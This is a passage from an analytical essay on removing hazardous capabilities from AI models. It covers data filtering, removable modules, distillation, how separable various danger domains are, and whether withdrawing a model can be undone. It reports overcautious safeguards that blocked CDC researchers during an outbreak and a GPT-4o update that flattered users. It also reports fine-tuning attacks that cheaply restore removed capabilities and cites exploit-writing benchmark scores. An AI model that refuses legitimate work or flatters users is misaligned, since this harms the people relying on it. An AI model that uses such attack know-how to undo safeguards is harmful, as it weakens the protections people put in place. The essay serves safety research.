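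Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the filter would cost less than $100, assuming that the attacker has suitable texts and knows how to fine-tune a language model. They note that the 17 hours O'Brien and colleagues reported on two chips covered four attack runs, so one run would take about 10 chip-hours, or $50. Filtering thus made an attack take more than ten times as long, but a skilled hobbyist could still carry one out.

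Filtering's advantage over unlearning also varies widely between experiments. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical text until the models predicted it as well as the unfiltered model did. The model trained with the stricter token filtering needed 13 times as much text as one treated with RMU, but the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much. When *Beyond Data Filtering* compared document filtering with RMU on Wikipedia biology, the factor was about seven. The factor of 1.5 was likely so small because the document filter missed medical sentences in otherwise nonmedical documents, so the model had less to relearn.

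Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured the trade-off directly in protein language models. These models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a chatbot learns from text. They help biologists predict what a mutation will do, but they might also help someone design a dangerous virus. Developers usually release them with open weights, and some already leave viral sequences out of the training data.

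The experiment compared versions of the model ESM-2, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on data with and without viral proteins. Error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the right amino acid, measured in nats, so a rise of 0.01 nats means about 1% less probability on average. Filtering changed the error on non-viral proteins by at most 0.008 nats at any size. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter, which also removed close relatives of viral proteins, raised the error on viral proteins by 0.161 nats, which means about 15% less probability for the right amino acid.

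When scaled from the smallest size to the largest, models trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much as unfiltered models at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% as much at predicting the effects of non-viral ones. For this kind of model, the benign capability barely depended on the data behind the hazardous one, contrary to what we would expect from the fourth premise.

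But the damage was uneven. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about three quarters of the 3-billion-parameter model's added error on viral sequences. The ability to predict mutation effects hardly changed for the family that includes influenza. The unfiltered models had been best at retroviruses, so filtering could reduce performance most there. A developer who looked only at the viral average would overestimate how well the filter protects against influenza.

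Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored performance at every model size. For the 3-billion-parameter model, matching the unfiltered model's error on viral proteins took 12 to 20 hours on a single high-end chip and cost $47 to $79. Restoring its ability to predict mutation effects took less than half as much computing. The attack slightly worsened performance on non-viral proteins, though that might not matter to an attacker interested in viruses. The attack used only one straightforward technique, and a more sophisticated one might cost less.

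Restoring the capability cost three to six times as much at 3 billion parameters as at 650 million, a little under a fivefold increase in size. If the cost kept rising roughly in proportion to size, restoring the capability in a model a hundred times larger than the largest one tested would cost several thousand dollars, a small fraction of that model's training cost. The trend is uncertain because each model was trained only once. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. This may be because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training data, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every size the same amount.

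The price doesn't include the data, which for viral proteins are mostly public. Filtering should protect better where the data are hard to get. When Maiwald and colleagues filtered out only some viral families, the models lost capability largely on those families, so they had not inferred the missing ones from their relatives. An attacker without the sequences would have had much more trouble restoring the capability.

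O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use hazardous text supplied in a prompt, so a user who only wants answers may not need to fine-tune the model. Circuit breaking helped against this because it reacts to the subject wherever the text comes from, and combining it with filtering worked better than using either alone. No combination stopped an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text.

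### Confining a subject to a removable part

Filtering the pretraining data produces one model with a fixed set of abilities. A vaccine laboratory gets the same model as an anonymous user, with the same gaps in virology, unless the developer pays for a second pretraining run. Gradient routing, a technique from 2024, lets the model learn the hazardous subject but directs what it learns into a part of the network that the developer can delete.

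In ordinary training, the algorithm calculates for each weight *w* a gradient *g*, which shows how the error would change if the weight changed, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Every document can change every weight. Gradient routing adds a mask *m* that depends on the weight and on the label of the document *d*:

Δ*w* = −η · *m*(*w*, *d*) · *g*,

where η sets the size of the step. If *m* is 0, the document leaves that weight alone. If *m* is 1, the document changes it as usual. (Practical training algorithms refine this rule, but the mask works the same way.)

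*Beyond Data Filtering* describes an improved version called Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for the hazardous subject. On text labelled hazardous, the model uses the whole network to predict the next token, but training changes only the reserved weights. On text labelled harmless, the algorithm switches off the reserved weights, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Text without a confident label trains the whole network normally. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

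SGTM has an advantage over filtering in how it handles unlabelled text, which includes any hazardous documents that a classifier misses. Most of what the model learns from those documents ends up in the reserved weights instead of spreading through the whole network. Labelled examples have already concentrated knowledge of the subject in those weights, so further text on it changes them the most. Researchers call this effect absorption.

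Absorption was strong in a test that aimed to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. A fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After the reserved weights were deleted, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network. With filtering, all of it would have leaked. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though these are tiny models and Spanish is unusually easy to tell from English.

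Biology on Wikipedia is a harder case, because articles on medicine and chemistry contain a good deal of it. In a model with 254 million parameters, SGTM reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons per layer for biology. The final model had a higher error on biology than one trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment, yet it kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects. Training with SGTM took about 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same general performance.

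Recovering the biology knowledge took 350 steps of fine-tuning on 92 million tokens of biology text, both for the SGTM model and for the strictly filtered one. A model treated with RMU recovered it in 50 steps, on 13 million tokens. So removal with SGTM was about as durable as leaving the articles out of training. But biology made up nearly 4% of the training text, probably more than a real hazardous subject would.

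Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules or GRAM, adds a small group of extra neurons to each layer for every hazardous subject. If *E*₁ is the layer's general-purpose part and *E*₂ to *E*₅ are the modules for four subjects, the layer's output is

*h*_out = *E*₁(*h*_in) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*_in) + … + *m*₅*E*₅(*h*_in).

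Here *h*_in is what the layer receives, and each *m* is a switch, 1 for on and 0 for off. Four switches give 2⁴ = 16 configurations from one training run, where filtering would need 16 runs. The configurations include one with all four on for a trusted laboratory and one with all four off for the public.

Anthropic's summary for general readers describes the general-purpose weights as frozen while the model learns from virology text. In the main experiment, which used a model with 800 million parameters, the training algorithm froze them only about half the time. Updating them more often makes the model better at virology but isolates that knowledge less. The algorithm also switched on a randomly chosen module while training on some of the general text, so that the rest of the network would work equally well with or without it.

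The four subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and code in Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each made up about 0.25% of the training text. Deleting a module removed its subject about as thoroughly as filtering did, with little effect on general performance. Switching on all four modules together worked well, although the model had never trained that way.

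A simpler method did nearly as well as GRAM in this experiment. Roland and colleagues trained a model on filtered data, froze it, and then trained a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each subject. Removing an adapter left the filtered model. The adapters interfered with one another when several were on at once, which gives GRAM an advantage if customers need different combinations. GRAM also did better at forgetting when half the training data had no labels. Its error on the forgotten subjects matched that of an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering and LoRA.

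Much of the remaining 60% is general language ability, since anyone who reads English well can predict many of the words in a virology paper. The missing labels were chosen at random, whereas a real classifier will tend to miss particular kinds of document, such as those that use unfamiliar terms. A module trained without labelled examples of a certain kind of text may not absorb the unlabelled ones. Roland and colleagues list classifier errors of this kind as an open question.

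When the experiment was repeated at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between the model with virology removed and an ordinary model of the same size grew with scale. But the larger models with virology removed were still better at virology than the smaller ones. An attacker cares more about what the model can do than about how far it lags behind a version they can't get. The trend therefore shows that removal keeps working as models grow, but not that large models with the module deleted are safer than small ones.

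GRAM's resistance to recovery is also less certain than SGTM's. The attack used about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and Roland and colleagues expect that a larger one would recover some of the capability. The attack did not grow with the models and their training data, which by itself would make larger models look more robust. GRAM matched filtering against this attack, so it may be as easy to reverse as Maiwald and colleagues found filtering to be.

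No one has tested how training such a model to follow instructions affects the modules, and it could strengthen or weaken their separation. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. A company that used it would also have to protect the full set of weights, because a thief who copied the model before the modules were deleted would get them too.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a new one

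Filtering and gradient routing cannot help once a model has learned a subject. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requires little labelling, as unlearning does, and has some of the durability of filtering. The developer first suppresses the capability with an ordinary unlearning method. Then a new network with random weights, the student, is trained to reproduce the outputs of the suppressed model, the teacher, on general text.

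An experiment in the same paper shows why the new network matters. The researchers trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another model of the same design, which they call the oracle, on English only. They then trained the bilingual model and a new network with random starting weights to imitate the oracle on both languages, until the outputs of each were almost identical to the oracle's. When they later taught all three models Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it quickly, while the new network learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The bilingual model still had Korean somewhere in its weights, which the new network had never learned by imitating the oracle. Two models can therefore behave alike but differ greatly in how easily someone can restore a capability.

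The oracle isn't available in practice, because making one means filtering the data and training again. So Lee and colleagues replaced it with models produced by three ordinary unlearning methods. Distillation made recovery much slower, both for Korean and for multiplication and division in a model that was meant to keep addition and subtraction. In some cases, the student resisted relearning almost as well as a model trained on filtered data.

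The result of distillation depends on the teacher. RMU worked poorly on arithmetic, leaving the model with 62% accuracy on the problems it was supposed to keep and 6.8% on those it was supposed to lose. Another method reached 80% and 1.3%. The student of the RMU model was also less resistant to recovery of the lost skill. Distillation can leave behind knowledge that is suppressed in the teacher's outputs, but the student can still learn whatever remains in them.

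Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one instead of discarding it. They call this method UNDO. If θ_u is the list of weights after unlearning and *N* is a list of random numbers, the student starts from

θ = (1 − α)θ_u + αβ*N*.

α controls how much of the old network is removed, and β controls how much noise replaces it. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = β = 1 the student is an entirely new network. A higher α made the removed capability harder to recover, but the student took more training to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant to recovery as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60% to 80% as much compute as that retraining. UNDO needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering needs a label for every document.

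Lee and colleagues had only enough compute to test a weak version of UNDO on a realistic model, Gemma-2-2B. They set α to 0.25 and trained the damaged network on text amounting to 0.015% of its original pretraining data. UNDO made the WMDP biology and cybersecurity knowledge harder to recover, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88%. Other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general knowledge. Lee and colleagues blame the short training, and a company with more compute might do better. So far, the strong results apply only to small models and easily separated subjects.

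Many companies already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. If a company plans to do this anyway, applying unlearning to the large model first adds little cost. The smaller model is then better protected than it would be with unlearning alone, but the original still needs guarding.

### How the approaches compare

The recovery costs in the table come from different subjects, models and attacks, so they show what researchers have measured rather than a ranking.

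| | Data filtering | Removable modules | Distillation after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the developer must name the danger | Before pretraining | Before pretraining | Before training the new network, which can be after someone finds the danger in the old one |
| What is lost | Harmless documents that the classifier flags, and some neighbouring knowledge | About 5–6% more computing with SGTM, and harmless knowledge in a deleted module | Most of the cost of retraining at full strength, or some general knowledge in a cheap version |
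| Measured recovery cost | $47–79 for a 3-billion-parameter protein model; under $100 for O'Brien and colleagues' models, by estimate | 92 million tokens with SGTM, seven times as many as with RMU; GRAM faced only about 0.5 million | In some tests close to that of a model that never learned the material, at 100 million parameters |
| Largest scale with a published size | 6.9 billion parameters | 5 billion parameters | 2 billion parameters, in the weak version only |

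For a company that hosts its model and doesn't offer fine-tuning, filtering the training data comes close to removing facts cleanly. The model doesn't contain the facts, so jailbreaks can't extract them, and the loss to other capabilities can be small. The fifth premise is too strong for that case. It is much better supported when the model is open-weight and an attacker has the missing texts, because every measured recovery took a tiny amount of training compared with pretraining.

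All three approaches depend on foresight. If a developer learns after pretraining that a model is dangerous in some unexpected way, it is too late to filter that subject out of the training data, and there is no separate module to delete. The developer can still use distillation, but this requires much of the compute of another training run and does nothing to copies of the old model. Even a developer who correctly predicts the danger needs examples of it, before it has caused harm, to train a classifier or guide unlearning.

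The dangerous material must also be separable from the rest of the training data, and most of the experiments used subjects that are. Medicine, Korean, Lisp and viral proteins have their own vocabulary or form, so a classifier can recognise them. Multiplication and division came closest to a skill that builds on others, but the training problems were already labelled. Engineers and attackers learn the same thing from a text on how programs mishandle memory, so no label or threshold can separate the harmful knowledge from the useful knowledge.

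Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when a dangerous capability overlaps substantially with wanted ones, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method. This could happen in their own set-up, where the cybersecurity module learned from security research papers and the general-purpose weights learned from ordinary code in mainstream programming languages. Deleting the module removes what it learned from the papers, but the model can still program, and Barez and colleagues expect a model to use programming when it reconstructs an exploit it was supposed to have lost.

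## How separable the main dangerous domains are

Few people ask a language model how to reconstruct a virus, but many ask it to write or repair code. The second premise (dangerous and benign capabilities share precursors) and the fourth (removing those precursors harms both) should therefore hold weakly for biological weapons and strongly for network attacks. The evidence mostly fits this, although some of the biological danger comes from general research skill, and writing exploits may be a narrower skill than finding software flaws.

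### Virology

Li and colleagues built the biology part of WMDP around the stages of making a weapon: choosing an agent, finding its design, building it, testing it and learning from the results. Their questions about building cover reverse genetics, the protocols for reconstructing a virus. Their questions about testing cover which laboratory assays measure which properties of a virus. Few other tasks use this knowledge. A model without it can help just as well with a blood test result or a school essay on photosynthesis.

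The damage from unlearning is correspondingly local. Zephyr-7B lost its ordinary virology after RMU, but its score on college biology held up. In Yi-34B, a larger model, the biology score on WMDP fell from 75.3% to 30.7%. After correction for guessing, the share of questions it could answer fell from about 67% to 8%. Its general knowledge score fell by two points. The later experiments with viral proteins and removable modules also took out a biological subject with little harm to the rest.

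RMU damaged harmless virology partly because of the retain set Li and colleagues chose. They had collected ordinary biology text for this purpose, but RMU worked better with general Wikipedia text, because material too similar to the forget set tended to reteach the model what it was losing. With RMU, protecting harmless virology therefore conflicted with removing hazardous virology. The conflict may come more from the method than from the subject, since Sondej and Yang later used ordinary biology as their retain set and got better results.

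Some people depend heavily on this knowledge. WMDP includes questions on engineering viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into a patient's cells. Li and colleagues acknowledge the benefits for gene therapy, but they judged that giving the general public this knowledge would do little good and could do harm. Their reasoning holds for the public but not for a gene therapy laboratory. Gain-of-function research, which enhances pathogens to study their pandemic potential, has the same problem. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted two attempts to use Claude for such research on dangerous viruses. Anthropic acknowledged that intent is difficult to determine, especially when sophisticated users hide their motives.

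Facts also matter less for some biological threats than for others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026, distinguishes two levels of danger. At the lower level, a model significantly helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. At the higher level, it replaces the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having reached only the lower level.

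Removing protocols and facts about known agents should help most at the lower level, where these are what the attacker lacks. An expert working on a new weapon contributes largely judgement about what to try next, which is also what a vaccine developer wants from a model. Opus 5 made significant gains over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Anthropic's automated tests of chemical and biological risk, and its scientific reasoning improved generally. If better reasoning caused the gains on the risk tests, deleting facts about known viruses would do little to reverse them.

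### Chemistry

WMDP includes chemistry questions, but Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry. They considered the questions useful for measuring hazards, but they were less certain than with biology and cybersecurity that the benefits of unlearning would outweigh the harm to the model's general capabilities. They did not test this, so their decision shows what people who knew the material expected, which is weaker evidence than a measurement.

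Dangerous chemical knowledge is plausibly hard to separate from ordinary chemistry. An attacker has to buy ingredients, synthesise the compound, purify and validate it, transport it unnoticed, and deploy it. Deployment requires knowing the compound's vapour pressure, solubility and density, and handling explosives requires knowing how stable they are. Chemists need the same information for paints, medicines and cleaning products.

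At the validation stage, a model's useful progress can also help an attacker. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 scores 10.2 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8 on organic chemistry tasks such as inferring a molecule's structure from spectroscopy data. Drug chemists use such data to check that a synthesis has produced the intended compound, and an attacker would want to make the same check.

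Removal might also bring less benefit than in biology, because many of the obstacles that Li and colleagues describe are practical. A malicious buyer can't rely on the large chemical suppliers, and reactions that need careful temperature control or the exclusion of oxygen are much harder outside a well-stocked laboratory. These obstacles remain regardless of what information the model can provide, although good advice could help an attacker get around some of them.

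In the closest thing to a test, Chen and colleagues' filter covered chemical weapons and did no significant harm to their models' ability in ordinary chemistry, though the models had little hazardous knowledge to lose. A developer could probably remove synthesis routes for a short list of known agents from a model with little harm to its other abilities. Stopping a capable model from working out another route would require removing much more chemistry, and Li and colleagues' worry is most convincing here.

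Stable Diffusion 2.0 is a popular but weak example of a training-data filter that removed too much. Stability AI released this open-weight image generator in November 2022 after filtering sexual imagery out of its training data, and users complained that it drew human bodies worse than the previous version had. The filter is a plausible cause, because one strict enough to catch nearly all nudity will also discard many harmless pictures of people, and Stability AI loosened it in version 2.1 a few weeks later. But version 2.0 also had a new text encoder, the component that interprets the user's prompt, so comparing it with its predecessor doesn't isolate the filter's effect. Even if the filter was to blame, the problem may only be that it discarded too many pictures of clothed people, which a more precise filter would avoid.

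### Cyber attack

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations because it was so good at attacking software. Rathod (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling this ability "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". The same improvements made the model better at patching flaws. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* also reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks. If this is right, Anthropic could not have prevented the ability by removing such tasks from the training.

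Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, suspects that most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning on inventing cyberattacks and defending against them. Such training would be practical because a program can check automatically whether an attack has worked. Whether this is right matters for removal, because a developer can leave out a stage of training that teaches attacks, but no company that sells a coding assistant can leave out better coding and reasoning.

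Anthropic attempted separation more directly with its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, a general-use model less capable than Mythos Preview and released about a week after Mythos Preview was announced. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by ITPro that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning to lower the model's cyber skills while sparing its other skills. Zvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, describes the model's cyber ability as similar to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6, but its accuracy on OfficeQA Pro, a test of reasoning about documents, rose from 57.1% to 80.6%, according to The Decoder.

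This apparent success has more than one possible explanation. The reduction may have cancelled out a gain in cyber skill that general improvement would otherwise have brought. Or the improvements, which included sharper vision, may have been of little use to an attacker anyway. A comparison with Opus 4.6 can't distinguish these explanations. Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a copy trained in the same way but without the reduction.

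Anthropic says it took the simpler precaution of intentionally avoiding cyber tasks when it trained Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Opus 5 still improved substantially at those tasks, which Anthropic attributes to the model becoming more capable in general. The table compares Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran these tests with its safeguards switched off, so the scores reflect what the models could do without them.

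| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: complete exploits in 250 trials | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

In OSS-Fuzz, the model gets about 830 entry points into open-source programs, with no hints about where the flaws are. It has to find a flaw and then develop it as far as it can towards an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to take control of the program. The Firefox test supplies known crashes in the browser, and ExploitBench supplies known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, so both measure exploitation alone. In CyScenarioBench, the model has to plan and carry out a multi-stage attack on a simulated network with active defences.

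Opus 5 closed 99% of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 at finding flaws, and between 31% and 75% of the gap on the other four measures. The ability to find flaws thus seems to follow general coding ability closely, as one would expect if engineers and attackers need the same skill up to the point where a flaw is found. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may differ more at finding flaws than their scores suggest, because both score about 80%, which may be near the limit of what this test can measure.

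Writing exploits is the better candidate for separate removal. It was also what worried Anthropic most about Mythos Preview. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and combine these into complete attacks. Opus 5 lags at this, and in September 2026 Anthropic reported that the newer Mythos 5.1 still substantially outperformed it on almost every cyber test. But leaving out deliberate cyber training did not keep the skill out of Opus 5, which produced 99 complete exploits on ExploitBench, compared with two for its predecessor.

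If Anthropic describes its training accurately, these figures count against Beren's hypothesis as a general explanation. They don't rule it out for Mythos, which is still ahead and might owe its lead to special training. If Anthropic is right that Mythos Preview had no such training either, avoiding cyber tasks can't explain why Opus 5 is behind, and later general models will probably catch up. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, mentions the argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already equals Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This would fit a general cause, although OpenAI could have trained its model for security work.

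"Not trained on cyber tasks" is also a loose description. A model that practises debugging learns a good deal about how programs mishandle memory, and its pretraining text presumably includes security articles. So Opus 5 shows that the training a good coding assistant needs is enough to produce hacking ability, but not that this ability can emerge from innocent material alone.

Unlearning results on WMDP look much better for cybersecurity than this would suggest. RMU reduced Yi-34B's score on those questions from 49.7% to 29.0%. After correcting for guessing, the share of answers the model knew fell from about 33% to 5%. But these questions mostly test facts, such as how attackers' standard tools work. Li and colleagues included only very simple exploit-writing tasks, although they say that turning a flaw into a weapon is often the hardest part of an attack and can take years. A developer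 could therefore make a model forget the names and commands of hacking tools but leave it able to write new ones. Li and colleagues also warn that removing security knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers.

### Persuasion and AI research

Persuading people requires an accurate idea of what they believe, arguments that bear on those beliefs, and clear language. A fraudster needs these, and so does a teacher or a doctor who wants a patient to take a medicine. If a developer removed any of these abilities from a model, it would also become worse at explaining things. The developer could target only manipulative tactics, such as false urgency, but a model that doesn't know these tactics can't warn users about scams that use them.

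The operator of a propaganda campaign has to persuade people, but also run accounts, coordinate posts and adapt when a platform intervenes. Anthropic tested a version of Opus 5 without safeguards and found it well below the ability needed to run such a campaign on its own. The model may lack sustained planning more than eloquence. If so, the missing precursor is an ability customers want for long office tasks, which Anthropic lists among the areas where Opus 5 improved most. This case against separability is inferred from what the tasks have in common, not from an attempt to remove the capability.

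AI research is a dangerous domain because a model that could do it unaided might speed up the development of more dangerous models. Anthropic tests for this ability with demanding software engineering tasks, such as making language model training run faster, optimising code for a particular chip and writing a compiler. Opus 5 exceeded the company's thresholds for top human performance on all but two of the tasks.

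Anthropic nevertheless judges that Opus 5 is not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers. It says AI speeds up the company's work mainly in carrying out engineering, and less in research judgement. The precursor that models already have is therefore the programming skill that customers pay for. The precursor they still lack, a sense of which experiments are worth running, would be just as valuable in medicine or physics. Neither skill is a promising candidate for removal from a commercial model.

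A developer can limit the use of the engineering skill. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added hidden safeguards against using the model to develop competing frontier models. In the announcement, quoted by Willison (2026), the company says these safeguards reduce the model's effectiveness by modifying prompts, shifting its internal activations or making small adjustments to its weights. It expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The figure is so low because the safeguards limit the skill only in certain uses, whereas removing it would affect nearly everyone who uses the model to program.

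### What over-restriction costs

Restrictions on deployed models give some idea of how much harmless work is closely related to a dangerous subject. Digital Trends and Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, both rely on a Wall Street Journal investigation, which reported that Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were trying to work with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. The investigation also reported that OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to make their models refuse large numbers of biology questions, because public health workers and drug researchers rely on the answers.

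In the CDC case, Anthropic blocked access to knowledge the model still had. A company can exempt a trusted user from a block within a day, but if Anthropic had removed the knowledge, the researchers would have needed a different model.

The press doesn't always observe this distinction. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is about Fable 5, which the article describes as blocked from cybersecurity tasks. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of the same model. Fable 5 has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available to a small number of trusted partners.

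Blocks can also catch a lot of harmless use. When Fable 5's safeguards intervene in a biology conversation, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut these substitutions by about 85% in the company's tests, which implies that most of the earlier interventions were unnecessary by Anthropic's later standard. The change lets Fable 5 answer more questions itself, including everyday ones about symptoms and laboratory results.

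Anthropic made a similar correction in cybersecurity. It expects Opus 5's safeguards to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's, because the new safeguards let users look for flaws in source code. They still block exploit writing, penetration testing and the scanning of compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need. The safeguards roughly separate finding flaws from exploiting them, but they do so by blocking requests, without changing the model's skills.

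These numbers are only indirect evidence for the fourth premise. A filter may confuse a question about a laboratory result with one about a weapon because they share vocabulary, even if the model uses different knowledge to answer them. The numbers do show how poorly a developer's first guess at the boundary can fit what people use a model for. Anthropic could correct its guess with an update, but a developer who had removed the same knowledge from the weights would have had to teach it to the model again.

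### The domains compared

In the table, a domain is separable if a developer could remove the dangerous capability from a model that attackers can't retrain, with side effects that most users would accept. Brackets show the confidence in each verdict.

| Domain | Kind of precursor | Benign dependents | Best evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, known agents | Specialised facts and protocols | Vaccine and gene therapy research; few everyday uses | Data filtering and removable modules, with little loss elsewhere | Largely separable (moderate) |
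| Virology, new agents | Specialised facts and research judgement | Most advanced biology | Opus 5's gains on risk tests alongside general gains, cause unknown | Partly separable at best (low) |
| Chemistry | Widely used facts and laboratory methods | Medicines, materials, industry | Li and colleagues' decision not to unlearn it; one filtering test without significant loss | Separable for a short list of agents, doubtful beyond that (low) |
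| Cyber attack, finding flaws | General coding skill | Debugging and securing software | Opus 5 nearly equal to Mythos 5 without deliberate cyber training | Not separable (fairly high) |
| Cyber attack, writing exploits | Coding skill and specialised technique | Penetration testing, judging how serious a flaw is | Opus 5 behind Mythos 5, but far ahead of Opus 4.8 | Partly separable, probably less so as models improve (moderate) |
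| Persuasion | Language and understanding of people | Teaching, medicine, most writing | Argument from shared skills | Not separable (moderate) |
| AI research | Software engineering and research judgement | Programming and all other sciences | Anthropic's research tests, which consist largely of engineering | Not separable (moderate) |

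## What makes a deployed AI technology irreversible

If a developer can't remove a dangerous capability from a model, the remaining option is to withdraw the whole model. The ability to find software flaws looks like such a capability. According to the sixth premise, wide use prevents withdrawal. Four things could hinder it: copies of the weights, public knowledge of how to build such a system, the dependence of users and institutions, and newer systems built on the old one. Only some of these can make withdrawal impossible, while the others make it slow and expensive. A government that took the danger seriously enough might accept the delay and expense.

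Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes irreversibility as a spectrum based on how hard it would be for a disarmed state to rearm. At one end, the state has dismantled its warheads but kept the components and everything else. At the other, it has given up its weapons and all means of producing them. Even then, a state that wants the bomb whatever the time and cost can probably build it again. The measure resembles recovery cost, except that a government, rather than an attacker, does the recovering.

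Disarmament also shows that withdrawing a technology means both ending its use and preventing its return. Copies, dependence and successor systems mostly make it harder to end its use, while public knowledge makes it harder to prevent its return.

### Copies of the weights

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. When an April 2025 update of GPT-4o turned out to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month from a single website.

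To reverse an open release, someone would have to find and delete every copy. Suppose 100,000 people hold the weights and 99.9% of them delete their copies. The remaining hundred copies work as well as the original, and their owners can make more. Each faulty car returned in a recall makes the roads safer, but a recall of weights achieves little unless it is almost complete, which is impossible in practice for a popular model.

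Stopping most people from using the model is more realistic, because the best open-weight models are now very large. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a September 2026 report by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. The weights of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists 64 or more specialised chips in its set-up for running it. Mozilla calls the model open but says most people who have the weights can't run it. Most users therefore depend on hosting companies, which a government could order to stop offering it.

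Such an order wouldn't stop a foreign state or a criminal group with enough rented chips. It would also protect less over time, as developers fit more ability into smaller models. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server was 10 points below the overall leader on a general index, and the best that fits on one chip was 23 points below.

A surviving copy of a model may become less dangerous over time, at least for cyberattacks, because its weights stay the same while software companies keep fixing the flaws that models of its generation can find. This helps much less with biological threats, because human immune systems can't be updated as often as software.

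### Whether people can uninvent a technology

Even if every copy disappeared, the people who trained the model could train another. Many consider this decisive, and often compare it to the atomic bomb, which they say nobody can uninvent. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that people could uninvent the bomb in an important but qualified sense.

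Their argument depends on the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be recorded in a document or computer file. Tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, is what people haven't put into words and perhaps can't, so they learn it from one another or by trial and error. If designing a bomb takes tacit knowledge, and the designers die without training successors, the skill is lost even though the physics textbooks survive. A country that wanted a bomb would then have to repeat something like the original invention.

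Attempts to copy the atomic bomb support MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their work, they recall that the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb in June 1945. Soviet physicists, with Stalin's full backing, took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also tried to copy the bomb. Although several British scientists had worked on the original, the copy also took longer than the Manhattan Project, and its design was significantly different. When MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American bomb designers, they found at most a few dozen with full experience. These designers insisted that their simulation programs, some with a million lines of code, did not replace human judgement.

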